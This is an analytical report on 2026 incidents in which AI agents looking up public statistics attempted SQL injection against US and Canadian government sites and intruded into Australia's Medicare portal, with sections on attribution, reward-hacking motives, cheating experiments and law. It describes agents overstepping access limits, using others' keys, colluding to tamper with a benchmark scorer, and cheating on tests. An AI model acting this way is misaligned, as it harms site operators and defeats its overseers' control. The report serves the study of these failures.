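We also can't simply add these clues together, because they may all have the same cause. An agent with restricted web access and a hard question about old statistics might use an archive, make a lot of requests and try something improper when it got stuck, whichever company it came from. OpenAI is still the natural first suspect, if only because it was running large numbers of agents on this sort of task in those weeks. That is a good reason to ask OpenAI about it, and Cable and colleagues were right not to go further.

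### The "oai" tag

The "OAI" tag on the requests to the Department of Education is additional evidence in that case. "OAI" is a common abbreviation for OpenAI, and agents on the German wiki used it. According to Nolan, about half of the accounts there had names that suggested OpenAI, including "OAIResearchMar26". The agents that sent the Education requests may have been labeling themselves in the same way.

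Cable and colleagues print one example of a tagged request. The tag consists of the letters "oai" and 17 digits. It is in an extra query parameter that the site presumably ignored and that is unrelated to the year, measure or state.

The digits appear to be a clock reading. Most computers can give the time as Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. In Unix time, the first ten digits would be 08:03:28 Coordinated Universal Time on June 17, 2026. Arquivo.pt stamped its copy 17 seconds later, at 08:03:45. The remaining seven digits would be a fraction of a second. A random ten-digit number would land that close to the stamp about once in 250 million tries, so the match in this example is almost certainly not a coincidence. Anyone can use the captures that Transluce released to check whether the other 10,000 or so tags follow the same pattern.

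If they do, the tag was probably there to make each address unique. Web services often save a reply and reuse it when the same address is requested again, so programmers who want a fresh copy commonly add the current time to the address. On this reading, a script added the tag automatically, and nobody meant it as a signature.

That makes the letters a little more believable as a clue, because whoever chose them had no audience in mind. But they are still weak evidence, since anyone can type three letters.

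Forgery is the least likely explanation. The public had not yet heard of the wiki agents in June, and anyone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to plant the evidence in a Portuguese web archive and rely on someone else to find it, which took three months.

The letters might also stand for the Open Archives Initiative rather than OpenAI. Its protocol lets libraries and archives share catalogue records, so it would be natural to find the letters near a web archive. But identifiers in that system normally have a colon and the name of the collection after "oai", and a school survey has no obvious use for them.

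It is harder to dismiss the possibility that someone other than OpenAI operated the agents using an OpenAI model. OpenAI sells access to its models, and a customer's script might well label them "oai". The tag would then correctly identify the model's maker, but not who set the task, chose the restrictions or should have been monitoring the agents.

The tag can implicate OpenAI in the attempted injection only if the tagged and untagged requests came from the same operator. Only about 5% of the requests that day carried the tag. The injection, as printed by Cable and colleagues, does not have it, and neither do the nine odd requests before it. Their tagged example came more than three hours earlier and asked for a different survey year.

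The tagged requests and the requests around the injection probably came from the same operator. Of the tagged requests, 99.6% used the same three parameters as the requests around the injection, and all of them went to the same database through the same foreign archive on the same day. Two unrelated operators are unlikely to have done that by chance. If many agents were at work, that would explain the missing tags, because each agent would have written its own small scripts, and only some of those scripts needed a tag to make each address unique. The agent that sent the ten odd requests changed the state field every time, so its addresses already differed without tags.

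The date also fits, since the requests came the day after activity on the wikis surged. A match with the start of the surge would be at least mildly surprising by chance, unlike a match with an ordinary day that month.

This evidence makes OpenAI the most likely operator of the agents on the department's site, but it is weaker than the evidence Transluce had for two of the attempts it described on September 23.

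### Links to agents that OpenAI had confirmed

In the September 23 report, Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare directly to the agents on the German wiki, citing shared targets, tactics and timing. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, so the researchers only needed to show that two sets of public records came from the same group of agents.

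Linking activity to particular agents is much easier when the agents have written down what they are looking for, as they did with the Australian prescription figures. The title of another page on the wiki combines Data USA, cashiers and master's degrees. Tactics alone would have supported a much weaker conclusion. In the New Mexico case, the researchers did not claim a direct link, even though earlier reporting had found that agents used the library's site too.

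The identification of the wiki agents had also relied on several kinds of evidence before OpenAI confirmed it. TechSpot lists account names in OpenAI's style, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, page requests from ChatGPT, and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. Azure accounted for 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, but many companies rent Azure from Microsoft. The visits from OpenAI's addresses are more persuasive, because people at OpenAI evidently had some reason to be interested in an almost abandoned German programming wiki. Those visits began on June 21, and the agents' activity collapsed a day later. On June 26, the wiki received visits from 33 of OpenAI's addresses.

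The public records of the two government cases contain no sender addresses. The table lists the two attempts alongside the three from the earlier report.

| Target | Date (2026) | Main evidence pointing to OpenAI | Transluce's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico library | May 25–26 | Similar tactics and timing | No direct link claimed |
| Data USA | May 28 | Shared target, tactics and timing with the wiki agents | Directly linked |
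| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Similar tactics and timing | Not confidently attributed |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | "oai" tag, timing | Appears to be OpenAI (September 25); no explicit attribution (September 30) |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Shared target, tactics and timing with the wiki agents | Directly linked |

Cable and colleagues seem to have applied much the same standard in both reports. The Canadian case resembles the New Mexico one, and they were cautious about both. The Education case is unusual because it has a label but no published match with the wiki, and they cite no post there about school counsellors or bullying. The wiki data is available to download, so it would be easy to search for such a post, and the result would strengthen or weaken the case.

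There is some reason to expect such a search to find nothing. The wiki agents worked through timed series of related questions, usually five at a time, with breaks in between to prepare for the next one, while DeepSearchQA's questions stand alone. OpenAI could have run both kinds of test at once, or built a series around a benchmark question. But if the agents on the department's site were OpenAI's, they may have been part of a separate run from the wiki agents.

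### Other developers' agents

DeepSearchQA is public, so the match with it doesn't help identify the operator, who could even be a hobbyist. The question is whether anyone other than OpenAI would have had agents that behaved like this.

Some other developers' agents try to get past websites' restrictions during benchmark runs. On October 14, Transluce's site published a volunteer's post, *Agents circumventing website restrictions for public benchmark runs*. According to the summary on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, the findings concern two models from the Chinese company MiniMax, two GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company. The attempts involved registration with the EPA, the US environmental regulator, and checks that websites use to keep bots out. The volunteer did not establish that any attempt had succeeded.

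This weakens the argument from tactics. If agents built on at least five models from three other developers also try to get around a restriction while answering benchmark questions, then doing so doesn't identify an agent as OpenAI's, and the behaviour looks like a common result of how companies train and test agents. ABC News also reports that several companies have disclosed in recent months that their models had behaved unpredictably or hacked into other organisations' systems.

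The post does not show that one of these models was behind the attempts on the two government sites. Getting past a bot check is less serious than an SQL injection, and nothing in the summary concerns the Department of Education or Library and Archives Canada. Knowing the model would not always reveal who ran the agent, because Z.ai and MiniMax have released many of their models for anyone to download and run.

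Two other volunteer posts on the same page describe methods closer to those in the government cases. In one, agents may have used urlquery.net to search historical newspapers in five archives. In the other, two automated workflows used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner and answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects. One workflow split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown in both cases. So Transluce's volunteers do not name OpenAI merely because an agent used somebody else's web service in an odd way to answer a benchmark question.

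The number of requests to the Department of Education makes it less likely that a hobbyist ran the agents. A person testing one model on 900 questions would have little reason to send 200,000 requests for a single question. A large developer might, especially if it was training a model by having it attempt the same question many times and rewarding the successful attempts. According to ABC News, Sam Altman described OpenAI's review as covering its agents' internet access during both training and evaluation. But a careless script can easily send 200,000 requests, and several companies other than OpenAI train models on a large scale.

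Any rival explanation for the requests to the department's site has to account for both their volume and their "oai" tag. Another large developer would have had little reason to use that tag, so a customer running OpenAI's models on a large scale would fit better. The Canadian site received only 899 requests, none with the tag, so they could plausibly have come from another developer or even an individual with an agent.

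### Who could settle it?

OpenAI could probably settle both cases fastest. If its agents made the requests, its records should contain the same web addresses at nearly the same times. The times in the "oai" tags seem to record when a script built each address, so OpenAI could match them to a particular run. OpenAI has said it is reviewing Transluce's findings.

A confirmation by OpenAI would be easy to believe because it would embarrass the company. A denial would be harder to assess, because outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had searched the wrong systems or kept incomplete records. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside the company, they could state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A similar investigation would make a denial about the government sites much more credible.

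OpenAI would also need to check both whether its own staff ran the agents and whether a customer did. It might be able to answer the second question from its customer records, but it would have privacy obligations to that customer and could not see what the customer's software did outside OpenAI's service.

Arquivo.pt is the best source that doesn't depend on OpenAI. Web servers normally log the address each request came from, so the archive's logs could show whether the tagged requests, the injection and the Canadian payloads came from the same place. That would be useful even if nobody could identify the place. But the archive may have deleted the logs, and European data-protection law limits what it could publish, because an internet address can count as personal data.

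The addresses might not identify anyone either. According to collusion.wiki, some of the wiki agents used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and others used servers rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean. A cloud company knows which customer was renting a server at a given time, but it would rarely tell a researcher without a legal order, so police or a court could find out more than Transluce can.

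Other developers could help by searching their records for the two sites. A match would clear OpenAI of operating the agents, but finding none would mean little unless most of the companies that run such agents took part and let somebody check their work.

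## Why would an agent looking up public statistics try to break into a website?

The most likely explanation is that the agents were scored only on their answers. An agent that couldn't get the data in the ordinary way tried other methods, and it had no reason to stop short of hacking, since that wouldn't lower its score. Cable and colleagues suggest this explanation for the requests to the Department of Education, which match a benchmark question. Any developer could set up a test this way, so the explanation doesn't depend on who ran the agents.

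### How scoring can encourage a break-in

On the counsellor question, DeepSearchQA gives one point for the right state and none for a wrong one, however the agent got there. Suppose an agent has a probability *q* of finding the answer by ordinary means and that, when those fail, an SQL injection would produce the answer with probability *p*. If the agent never attempts an injection, its expected score is *q*. If it attempts one whenever ordinary means fail, its expected score is

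*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*,

which is higher for any *p* above zero. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance is worth taking when failure costs nothing.

If the scorer detected a fraction *d* of the attempts and deducted *k* points for each one, an attempt would raise the agent's expected score only when its chance of success, *p*, was greater than *dk*. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of success and a one-point deduction, the scorer would need to detect only slightly more than one attempt in a hundred for injections to lower the expected score. But a scorer that checks only the final answer can't detect any of them.

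An agent could pick up this habit in training, without reasoning that a break-in would help. Developers often train a model by having it attempt a question many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model to make the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjustment often applies to the whole attempt, because the score doesn't show which steps helped. If an agent tried an injection attack, got nothing, and then found the figures in a spreadsheet, training could make both steps more likely. Over many attempts a useless step should gain little, but the score doesn't discourage it either.

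The operator has not said whether the agents on the two government sites were being trained or only tested. If they were only being tested, their scores could not have changed the model, so any such habit must have come from earlier training.

The operator may also have created some of the obstacles. Majid and colleagues think the agents had a limited tool for fetching pages and put much of their ingenuity into getting something closer to a full web browser. Many statistics sites present their figures in interactive charts. A person can click on the chart to read a number, but a program that can only fetch the page may get almost nothing. An agent can therefore fail to answer a question that is easy for a person, even when the site hasn't blocked the agent.

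### The three attempts reported on September 23

The best evidence for this explanation comes from three attempts that Cable and colleagues described a week before their report on the government sites. They found that in each case, agents working on a task unrelated to security tried to get data by normal means, failed, and then tried several kinds of exploit against the service that held it.

Between May 25 and June 21, agents targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library, then Data USA, and finally the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Majid and colleagues found searches for university statistics on Data USA. At the Australian institute, the agents were looking for prescription figures. The institute publishes data through Tableau, a program for making interactive charts, so the agents may well have run into the problem with charts there.

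Cable and colleagues counted few attack payloads in each of the three attempts and found no sign that any of them worked. If the agents had set out to break into these services, we would expect more attacks and fewer attempts to get the data in other ways.

The clearest step-by-step record is of an earlier case, the search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics on March 6. The agent first requested the data directly, then used a service that converts web pages to text, and finally wrote a small program. It changed its methods but kept looking for the same figures, as we would expect if it was trying to answer a question.

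Agents also used methods that fall between a workaround and a hack. According to Fortune, the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents searched the web for access keys other people had left exposed and used them to get figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. The FBI publishes those figures anyway. The table orders the methods by how far they depart from normal use of a website, but no single agent is known to have tried them all.

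| Method | Where agents tried it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Thai drug-enforcement statistics | The site publishing the data |
| Request through another web service | Thai statistics, US Department of Education | The other service being open to anyone |
| Visiting a site's staging environment | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Data USA | Developers leaving it reachable |
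| Using somebody else's access key | FBI crime statistics | The owner leaving the key exposed |
| Attacking the site's software | New Mexico library, Data USA, Australian institute, both government sites | A security flaw |

The Department of Education fits this pattern less well, because its site seems to have been answering ordinary requests. An agent could cover the whole country with about 50 requests. The injection would have saved it from making them, so it looks more like a shortcut than a last resort. Axios described the agents on the German wiki as taking a timed test. If the agents on the department's site also faced a time limit, a shortcut might have helped them.

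Transluce connected the Data USA and Australian attempts to the agents on the German wiki, but *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) said Transluce had connected them to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The mistake matters because OpenAI had given the Hugging Face agents a hacking test, which would be a natural explanation for their attack, while the wiki agents had only been looking things up.

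One case in the same article doesn't fit this explanation well. Transluce found signs in mid-September of failed attempts to hack into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade there, which wouldn't help an agent look up information. These agents may have had a different kind of task. They may also have been unrelated to the earlier ones, since the wiki story was already public by then.

### Did the agents learn this in training?

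Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have picked up the behaviour over one or more training runs. In November 2025 the agents may have been using urlquery.net only to look things up. By March they were finding ways around limits on their access, and by May and June they were trying to get past websites' defences. Cable and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with this idea but does not prove it.

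That seems right, because other explanations fit the same sequence. A developer might have replaced one model with a more capable one between November and May, or moved on to harder questions. The November records may not come from the same agents.

The growth in activity could also have made it look as if the agents had learned to be more aggressive. If one request in every 10,000 was an attack throughout the period, a burst of 300 requests in November would have had a 3% chance of containing an attack, while 20,000 requests in the spring would have contained two on average.

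The developer could test the idea by giving the same questions to versions of the model saved at different stages of training. If later versions attempted more break-ins per question, that would be strong evidence that the model learned the behavior in training. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the wiki agents as models that OpenAI was training, so saved versions of at least those agents may exist.

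Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for a different incident, in which agents in a British security test attacked real organisations. It points out that developers had trained these models on large numbers of hacking reports, and finds it unsurprising that a model would do what those reports describe. This helps explain how an agent looking for school statistics could attempt SQL injection, but not why it would, since any capable model has been trained on descriptions of the technique and nearly all of the agents' requests were harmless. The hacking reports and the scoring probably both contributed.

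### Experiments on cheating

Researchers can measure how often a score leads a model to break rules by running experiments, where they choose the task and count every attempt. Public records aren't enough to work this out, because outsiders don't know how many agents had the chance to break rules and didn't.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025) reports how often OpenAI's o3 cheated in tests of its technical ability. On a set of research-engineering tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or 30%. In one task, it was asked to make a program faster and interfered with the timer instead. On a broader set of software tasks, the same model cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to o3 being able to read the scoring code in the first set but usually not in the second.

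*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming problems whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, which counts as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems in one version. The models cheated less when they could report that a problem was impossible. This suggests that giving agents some credit for saying "I could not get this figure" would also help in look-up tasks, because they would have less to gain from an injection.

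These were coding tests, and a model that tampers with a test on its own machine harms nobody else. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally observed something closer to the government cases. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models work through security challenges on them, such as finding a protected piece of data. Across 122 runs, AISI counted 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet (technical report, quoted in Willison 2026). If each instance came from a separate run, this happened in about 16% of runs. The agents' attempts on real people and organisations failed.

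This shows that agents can carry an attack beyond their assigned target, but it is weaker evidence about agents that nobody asked to attack anything. The institute had also switched off the models' safety filters.

The choice of model matters too. Zhong and colleagues tested models from several developers on ImpossibleBench, and some models cheated much more often than others. Since every model got the same problems, a tempting task cannot fully explain the cheating, and how a developer trains its models evidently matters a great deal.

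Even a low rate of cheating can produce many cases. If a model cheated in 1% of runs, a developer that ran 10,000 agents would see about 100 of them cheat.

### The motive in the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face investigators could read the agents' messages to one another. According to METR, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on several large projects to find a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer of ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were taking. The attack grew out of these projects.

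That supports the idea that scoring can drive agents to hack, but the agents that targeted the Department of Education's website probably weren't trying to fool the scorer. If their injection had worked, it would have returned real statistics, and they would have earned their point with a correct answer. Perfectly protecting the scorer might therefore have prevented the Hugging Face attack but not this one.

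METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Training may have rewarded cooperation in some other way, but Redwood Research notes that earlier incidents from training were outside the investigation's scope, so it could not establish whether this was the case.

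### Does "rogue" explain anything?

Some critics object to how people describe these incidents. KUNM's *FRI* (2026), a bulletin from a New Mexico public radio station, reported that an OpenAI system "went rogue" and tried to hack the university's library, among other targets. Transluce also uses the word "rogue". In the Associated Press headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), the models get the blame.

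Rieger (2026) summarises the objection under the heading "No, AI is not autonomously hacking", writing that people tend to treat AI as human and that even METR's researchers described agents as "misleading" and "colluding". Rieger recommends a podcast conversation between Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist, about how these programs work and where humans are responsible. They were discussing Hugging Face, but the point also applies to the government sites. Techlore likewise calls the models "pattern recognition machines", rejects the picture of a "terminator-style, rogue AI", and criticises how the companies responded.

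The critics are largely right about "rogue". The word suggests an agent that departed from what its maker built it to do. If the scoring explanation is correct, the agent did roughly what its training had rewarded, and people chose the scoring, the tools, the web access and the amount of monitoring. We don't know that the agents disobeyed an instruction, since the operator has not published what it told them. Rieger notes that early signs of the Hugging Face incident appeared in May and that OpenAI did not act on them. Calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from that human failure.

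Willison put it better, writing that the British institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which makes clear who was responsible. The word "accidentally" is still needed because the agents chose those companies as targets and nobody at the institute did. That is the main difference between these incidents and ordinary carelessness with software.

"Hack" is easier to defend because it describes what a request does. An SQL injection is an attack on a database whether a criminal, a student or a program sends it. The word is more doubtful when a site may have led the agent to the data. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal's own code may have done this. That doubt doesn't apply to the injection at the Department of Education, because the site never directed visitors to send it commands.

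It is also reasonable to talk about what an agent was trying to do, as long as this helps predict its behaviour. In the Thai case, if we say the agent was trying to get the drug-enforcement figures, we can predict that it would try something else after each failure, which we couldn't predict from a list of the methods it had already used. We can use that description without believing that the agent had feelings or understood the law.

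### Inferring a motive from requests alone

It is harder to answer the complaint that the agents' motive at the two government sites is guesswork, because Cable and colleagues had only the agents' requests, not their reasoning.

The evidence for what task each agent had been given varies by case. It is clearest for the Australian attempt, because an agent on the German wiki asked the others for the prescription figures and the technical names it needed to retrieve them. At the Department of Education, the benchmark question provides a likely task, although the requests around the injection did not concern bullying. For Library and Archives Canada, we know only that the searches were about divorces from 1905 to 1911. Nobody has identified a question on that subject that an operator might have been using.

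The explanation that the agents were looking up statistics accounts for all of the traffic, including the small part that was hostile. The main alternative is that somebody told them to test the sites' security, but the traffic would be odd for a security test. At the Department of Education, the tester would have sent more than 200,000 requests to make a single textbook injection attempt. In Canada, 886 of the 899 requests were ordinary searches. A tester would also have had little use for old divorce records.

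The agents' reasoning would be better evidence, but it might not be conclusive either, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its actions. There can also be too much of it to read. Rieger reports that METR had the full Hugging Face data for only two days and had to analyse it with AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". The Department of Education case would be much easier, because it involved only ten requests in those 37 seconds on June 17, and a person could read the reasoning behind all of them in an afternoon.

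## Was this hacking, and how serious was it?

The agents tried to hack both websites and, as far as anyone knows, gained nothing. Most of what they did on government sites was milder, though some of that milder activity still broke rules.

### From heavy use to a break-in

Website operators complain about heavy collection, rule-breaking, probing and compromise, and press reports often don't distinguish between the four. Heavy collection is requesting ordinary pages very fast or in very large numbers. Rule-breaking is getting data in a way the site's operator has forbidden.

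| Conduct | Reported acts | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy collection | Requests for US school statistics; ordinary searches for Canadian divorce records | No impact that the US department observed |
| Breaking a site's rules | Attempt to register for a data key with a disposable email address; apparent attempt to use exposed keys | No known access to non-public data |
| Probing | Injection attempt at the Department of Education; 13 hostile queries in Canada; attempts to reach a naval history site's management pages | No sign of success |
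| Compromise | Intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | The agent read non-public files and wrote to the server |

The injection attempt at the Department of Education is hard to classify. A pure probe only tests for a weakness, but this request would also have used it, because a vulnerable site would have returned every state's figures. So it was a failed attempt at a compromise, which is what most people mean by a hacking attempt. Reuters was right to use that phrase for the Canadian case too, where some of the 13 queries were also injection probes.

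Worse conduct doesn't always do more harm. An injection attempt does no harm to a site with the standard defence, but bots that slow a site down harm its real visitors, as users of the Canadian archive's search tool had already found.

### The wider activity on US government sites

Transluce found much more activity that Cable and colleagues describe as "short of hacking". The agents visited the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They also visited the websites of state agencies in California, Illinois, Maryland, New York and Texas. Bot Mutiny also lists Kansas among the states.

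The agents' tactics included sending massive numbers of requests, altering web addresses, using disposable email accounts, trying to get around anti-bot systems, guessing the names of downloadable files, and reusing exposed credentials. Three cases show how much the seriousness varied.

In one, agents tried to register for a data key from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Commerce Department agency that publishes figures such as gross domestic product. The key identifies a registered user, so the agency can tell who is requesting data and how much. The agents gave a disposable email address and listed their organisation as "OpenAI Research". If they were OpenAI's agents, the name was roughly true and only the address was misleading. But, like the "oai" tag, the name is weak evidence of who ran them.

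In another case, agents apparently tried to get Census Bureau data with keys that other people had left exposed. The bureau gives out keys for free, so using these would have been convenient but wouldn't have given the agents access to secrets. Using someone else's key is still worse than sending too many requests, because the agency may block or blame the key's owner.

The third case comes closest to hacking. From April 23 to May 18, programs tried to open the content-management pages of a US Navy history website run by the Naval History and Heritage Command. Staff use such pages to edit a site, and ordinary visitors do not need them, although a program that guesses web addresses could reach them by accident. Bot Mutiny reports no evidence of access to sensitive military information, which a public history site is unlikely to hold anyway.

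OpenAI has confirmed a small part of this activity. It said that its models accessed public information on two SEC websites and public Census data, and that it found no use of SEC credentials and no access to accounts or non-public information.

### What American law requires

The main anti-hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which appears in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The offence closest to these events is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, and obtaining information as a result. Information from any federal department or agency counts, and the text does not require it to be secret.

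The injection at the Department of Education apparently obtained nothing, so a prosecutor would have to charge an attempt. Under the Act, attempts carry the same penalties as completed offences. The maximum for a first offence of this kind is normally a year in prison, rising to five years if, for example, the accused acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

The Act does not define an attempt, but federal courts generally look for intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Sending the injection would probably count as a substantial step, but intent would be harder to prove. The Act's definition of a "person" includes companies and other legal entities as well as individuals, but does not mention software. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that someone who ran the agents had that intent, and there is no sign that any of them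 wanted the agents to send an injection or knew that they would.

Running agents that might do this was perhaps reckless, but under the Act recklessness matters mainly when somebody has damaged a computer, and even then the accused must have intentionally accessed it without authorisation. A civil suit would face the same problem. A victim with at least $5,000 in losses over a year, including the cost of investigating, can sue over a violation of the Act, but not over negligent software design.

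There is also some doubt about whether the injection would have exceeded authorised access. Under the Act, people exceed their authorised access when they use it to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain", and everyone was entitled to these school statistics. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the phrase narrowly and ruled for a police officer who had searched a database for an improper purpose, because he was allowed to use that database.

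A prosecutor could argue that nobody had authorised visitors to send commands to the database. That seems stronger than the argument a defence lawyer could make, that the agent was only after figures the site gave to everybody. *Van Buren* makes it considerably harder to prosecute someone under this Act for merely breaking a site's rules, such as by using a disposable email address.

### What Canadian law requires

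Section 342.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* applies to anyone who "fraudulently and without colour of right" obtains a computer service or intercepts a function of a computer system. Colour of right is an honest belief that one was entitled to act as one did. Koutsogiannis (2017), writing for a Montreal law firm, explains that a court must find both fraud and a lack of colour of right, and counts four offences in the section. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, but prosecutors can choose a less serious procedure.

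One of the four offences can apply even when an attack fails. As worded in Department of Justice Canada's *Unauthorized use of computer* (2003), it covers a person who uses a computer system, or causes someone or something else to use it, with intent to commit certain other computer offences, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the archive's database had released anything. The words "causes to be used, directly or indirectly" might also cover a person who acts through an AI agent, but that person must still have acted fraudulently and with the required intent. Canada's general rule on attempts, in section 24 of the code, also requires intent.

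Heavy traffic could fall under another offence, mischief in relation to computer data, which includes interfering with other people's lawful use of data. *Cybercrime and the Criminal Code*, a guide from the RCMP, Canada's federal police, gives the example of a gamer who uses a purpose-built tool to knock a friend offline. According to the guide, the offender must act wilfully. The people who set an agent to look up old divorces presumably did not want to disrupt the archive.

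Both countries' laws depend on what a person intended, and the most likely explanation of these attempts is that no person intended them. Courts sometimes treat an employee's conduct and state of mind as the company's, but it would be hard to do the same with an agent and its operator, because it is far from clear that an agent has a state of mind in the legal sense. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a company that kept running its agents after learning that they attacked websites. Outsiders do not know what this operator had learned by June.

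So an act can be a hacking attempt in the technical sense even if nobody committed a crime.

### Why the attempts did little harm

Neither government has reported any damage, and Cable and colleagues found no case in their datasets of agents reaching non-public information. The attempts were also crude. Public websites receive hostile requests all the time, as Canada's government said of its own sites, so a site that can't withstand a textbook injection attack has probably already lost data to somebody else.

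If the injection at the Department of Education had worked as intended, the agent would have received only public statistics. The same weakness might have exposed other records, but an agent looking for school statistics would have had little reason to seek them.

These are good reasons to rate the harm as very low. But they depend heavily on the two sites' defences and the kind of data kept there, so they are less reassuring about what the agents might do elsewhere.

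### The intrusion in Australia

About 31 hours after the injection attempt at the Department of Education, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public Australian government website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies.

In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The agent ran into repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. It reached public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Albanese said that investigators had found no evidence of a wider compromise of the responsible agency's network and did not believe the agent had accessed personal information.

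News reports disagree about the date. Albanese said it was June 18. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, gives about 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, gives July 18, which looks like a mistake.

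According to OpenAI's email to the agency, which Information Age quotes, the model discovered that it could send commands through the public part of the portal and that the server would run them without a login. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up ongoing access.

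The test file is odd because an agent doesn't need to write anything to a server to look up spending on medicines. It may have been checking whether it could use the server to run a larger search, or how much control it had. Either way, the file makes it harder to dismiss the intrusion as an accident of the portal's design. The doubts Martin reported about the portal's code could explain how the agent found the opening, but the agent also made the server carry out instructions and left a file on it, which goes well beyond following a link.

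Even this successful intrusion seems to have done limited harm. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not particularly sensitive", had not been behind "a particularly high fence" and had since become public. The government still had to close the portal, which researchers and academics often used, and move the data to more secure systems. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the intrusion as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

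In both the Australian and American cases, agents were looking up public statistics on a government site, and there is no sign that anyone had asked them to attack it. OpenAI was responsible in the Australian case and is the most likely operator in the American one. According to Information Age, the Australian agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal.

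The failure at the Department of Education is good evidence about the site's defences but not about the agent's restraint. We should be more careful about the Canadian case, because another company's agents may have been involved. The public descriptions of the Medicare intrusion also don't establish that the agent's method was as crude as a textbook injection.

Crude methods can work if agents try them on enough sites. Suppose one public website in 50 has a weakness that a crude attempt would find. An agent that tries one site has a 2% chance of getting in, while agents that try 50 sites have about a 64% chance of getting into at least one, even if they are no better at hacking.

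### An attack that nobody ordered

Marles said he was concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in. Such an attack is less dangerous than a criminal's in one respect, because an agent looking for a spending figure has no obvious use for stolen passwords or lasting access to the network. OpenAI reported no sign of either at the Medicare portal.

However, governments discourage hacking partly by threatening to punish hackers, which does little good when no person has decided to attack. Governments can put pressure on the company that runs the agents, but the company may not know what its agents are doing, and OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare intrusion only in August. An employee who knows nothing about hacking could cause an attack by giving an agent a research task. This is the best reason to take the two failed attempts more seriously than their results suggest.

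The fact that the targets were government websites is a weaker reason for concern, since agents looking up official statistics naturally end up there. Still, the possible consequences are more serious, because the same agencies may hold sensitive records on other systems and their security staff could mistake an agent's requests for the work of a foreign intelligence service. DiMolfetta notes that former officials warned in August that autonomous agents could unintentionally intrude into government systems.

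### Does the volume matter?

More than 200,000 requests in a day sounds like an attack in itself. For comparison, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and that substantially strains the service.

The requests to the Department of Education meet the first half of that definition but apparently not the second. The department observed no impact on its services, and a little over two requests a second is a modest load for a well-run public website. The load on Portugal's web archive may have been heavier, since it had to fetch and save the pages.

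Schmitz and colleagues searched for cases of flooding in 12 countries, not including Canada, and found 84 possible ones. They included a case only if officials or another credible source had blamed AI for the change in demand, so the dataset can't show how much of the increase AI caused. In nearly all of the cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. The researchers found no clear evidence yet of more sophisticated uses, such as agents navigating government websites on their own.

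The traffic that Transluce found looks like an early example of what was missing from that study, but the consequences are different. Some German social courts blame AI-written claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and each claim takes up the time of judges and clerks. A computer can answer a request for a state's school statistics in a fraction of a second, so an agency can handle an enormous number of requests before they add to its staff's workload. The study therefore gives little reason to regard the volume on June 17 as serious in itself, and more reason to worry about agents one day filing claims and complaints at that rate.

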